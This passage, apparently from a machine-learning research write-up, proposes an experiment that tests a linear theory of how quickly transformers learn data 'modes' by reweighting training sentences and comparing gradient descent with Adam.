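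A stronger test would repeat or remove sentences so that one mode becomes, say, twice as strong while the others stay nearly the same, then train a new model from the same starting weights. The theory predicts that the model would learn this mode in about half the time and the other modes in about the same time as before. Researchers would have to run the test with both plain gradient descent and Adam, because Adam rescales gradients, which can weaken or even reverse the effect of strength. If the predicted change appeared under gradient descent but not under Adam, the optimiser would be the likely cause. If it appeared under neither, that would count against using the linear theory for transformers, even with the matrix chosen to suit them.
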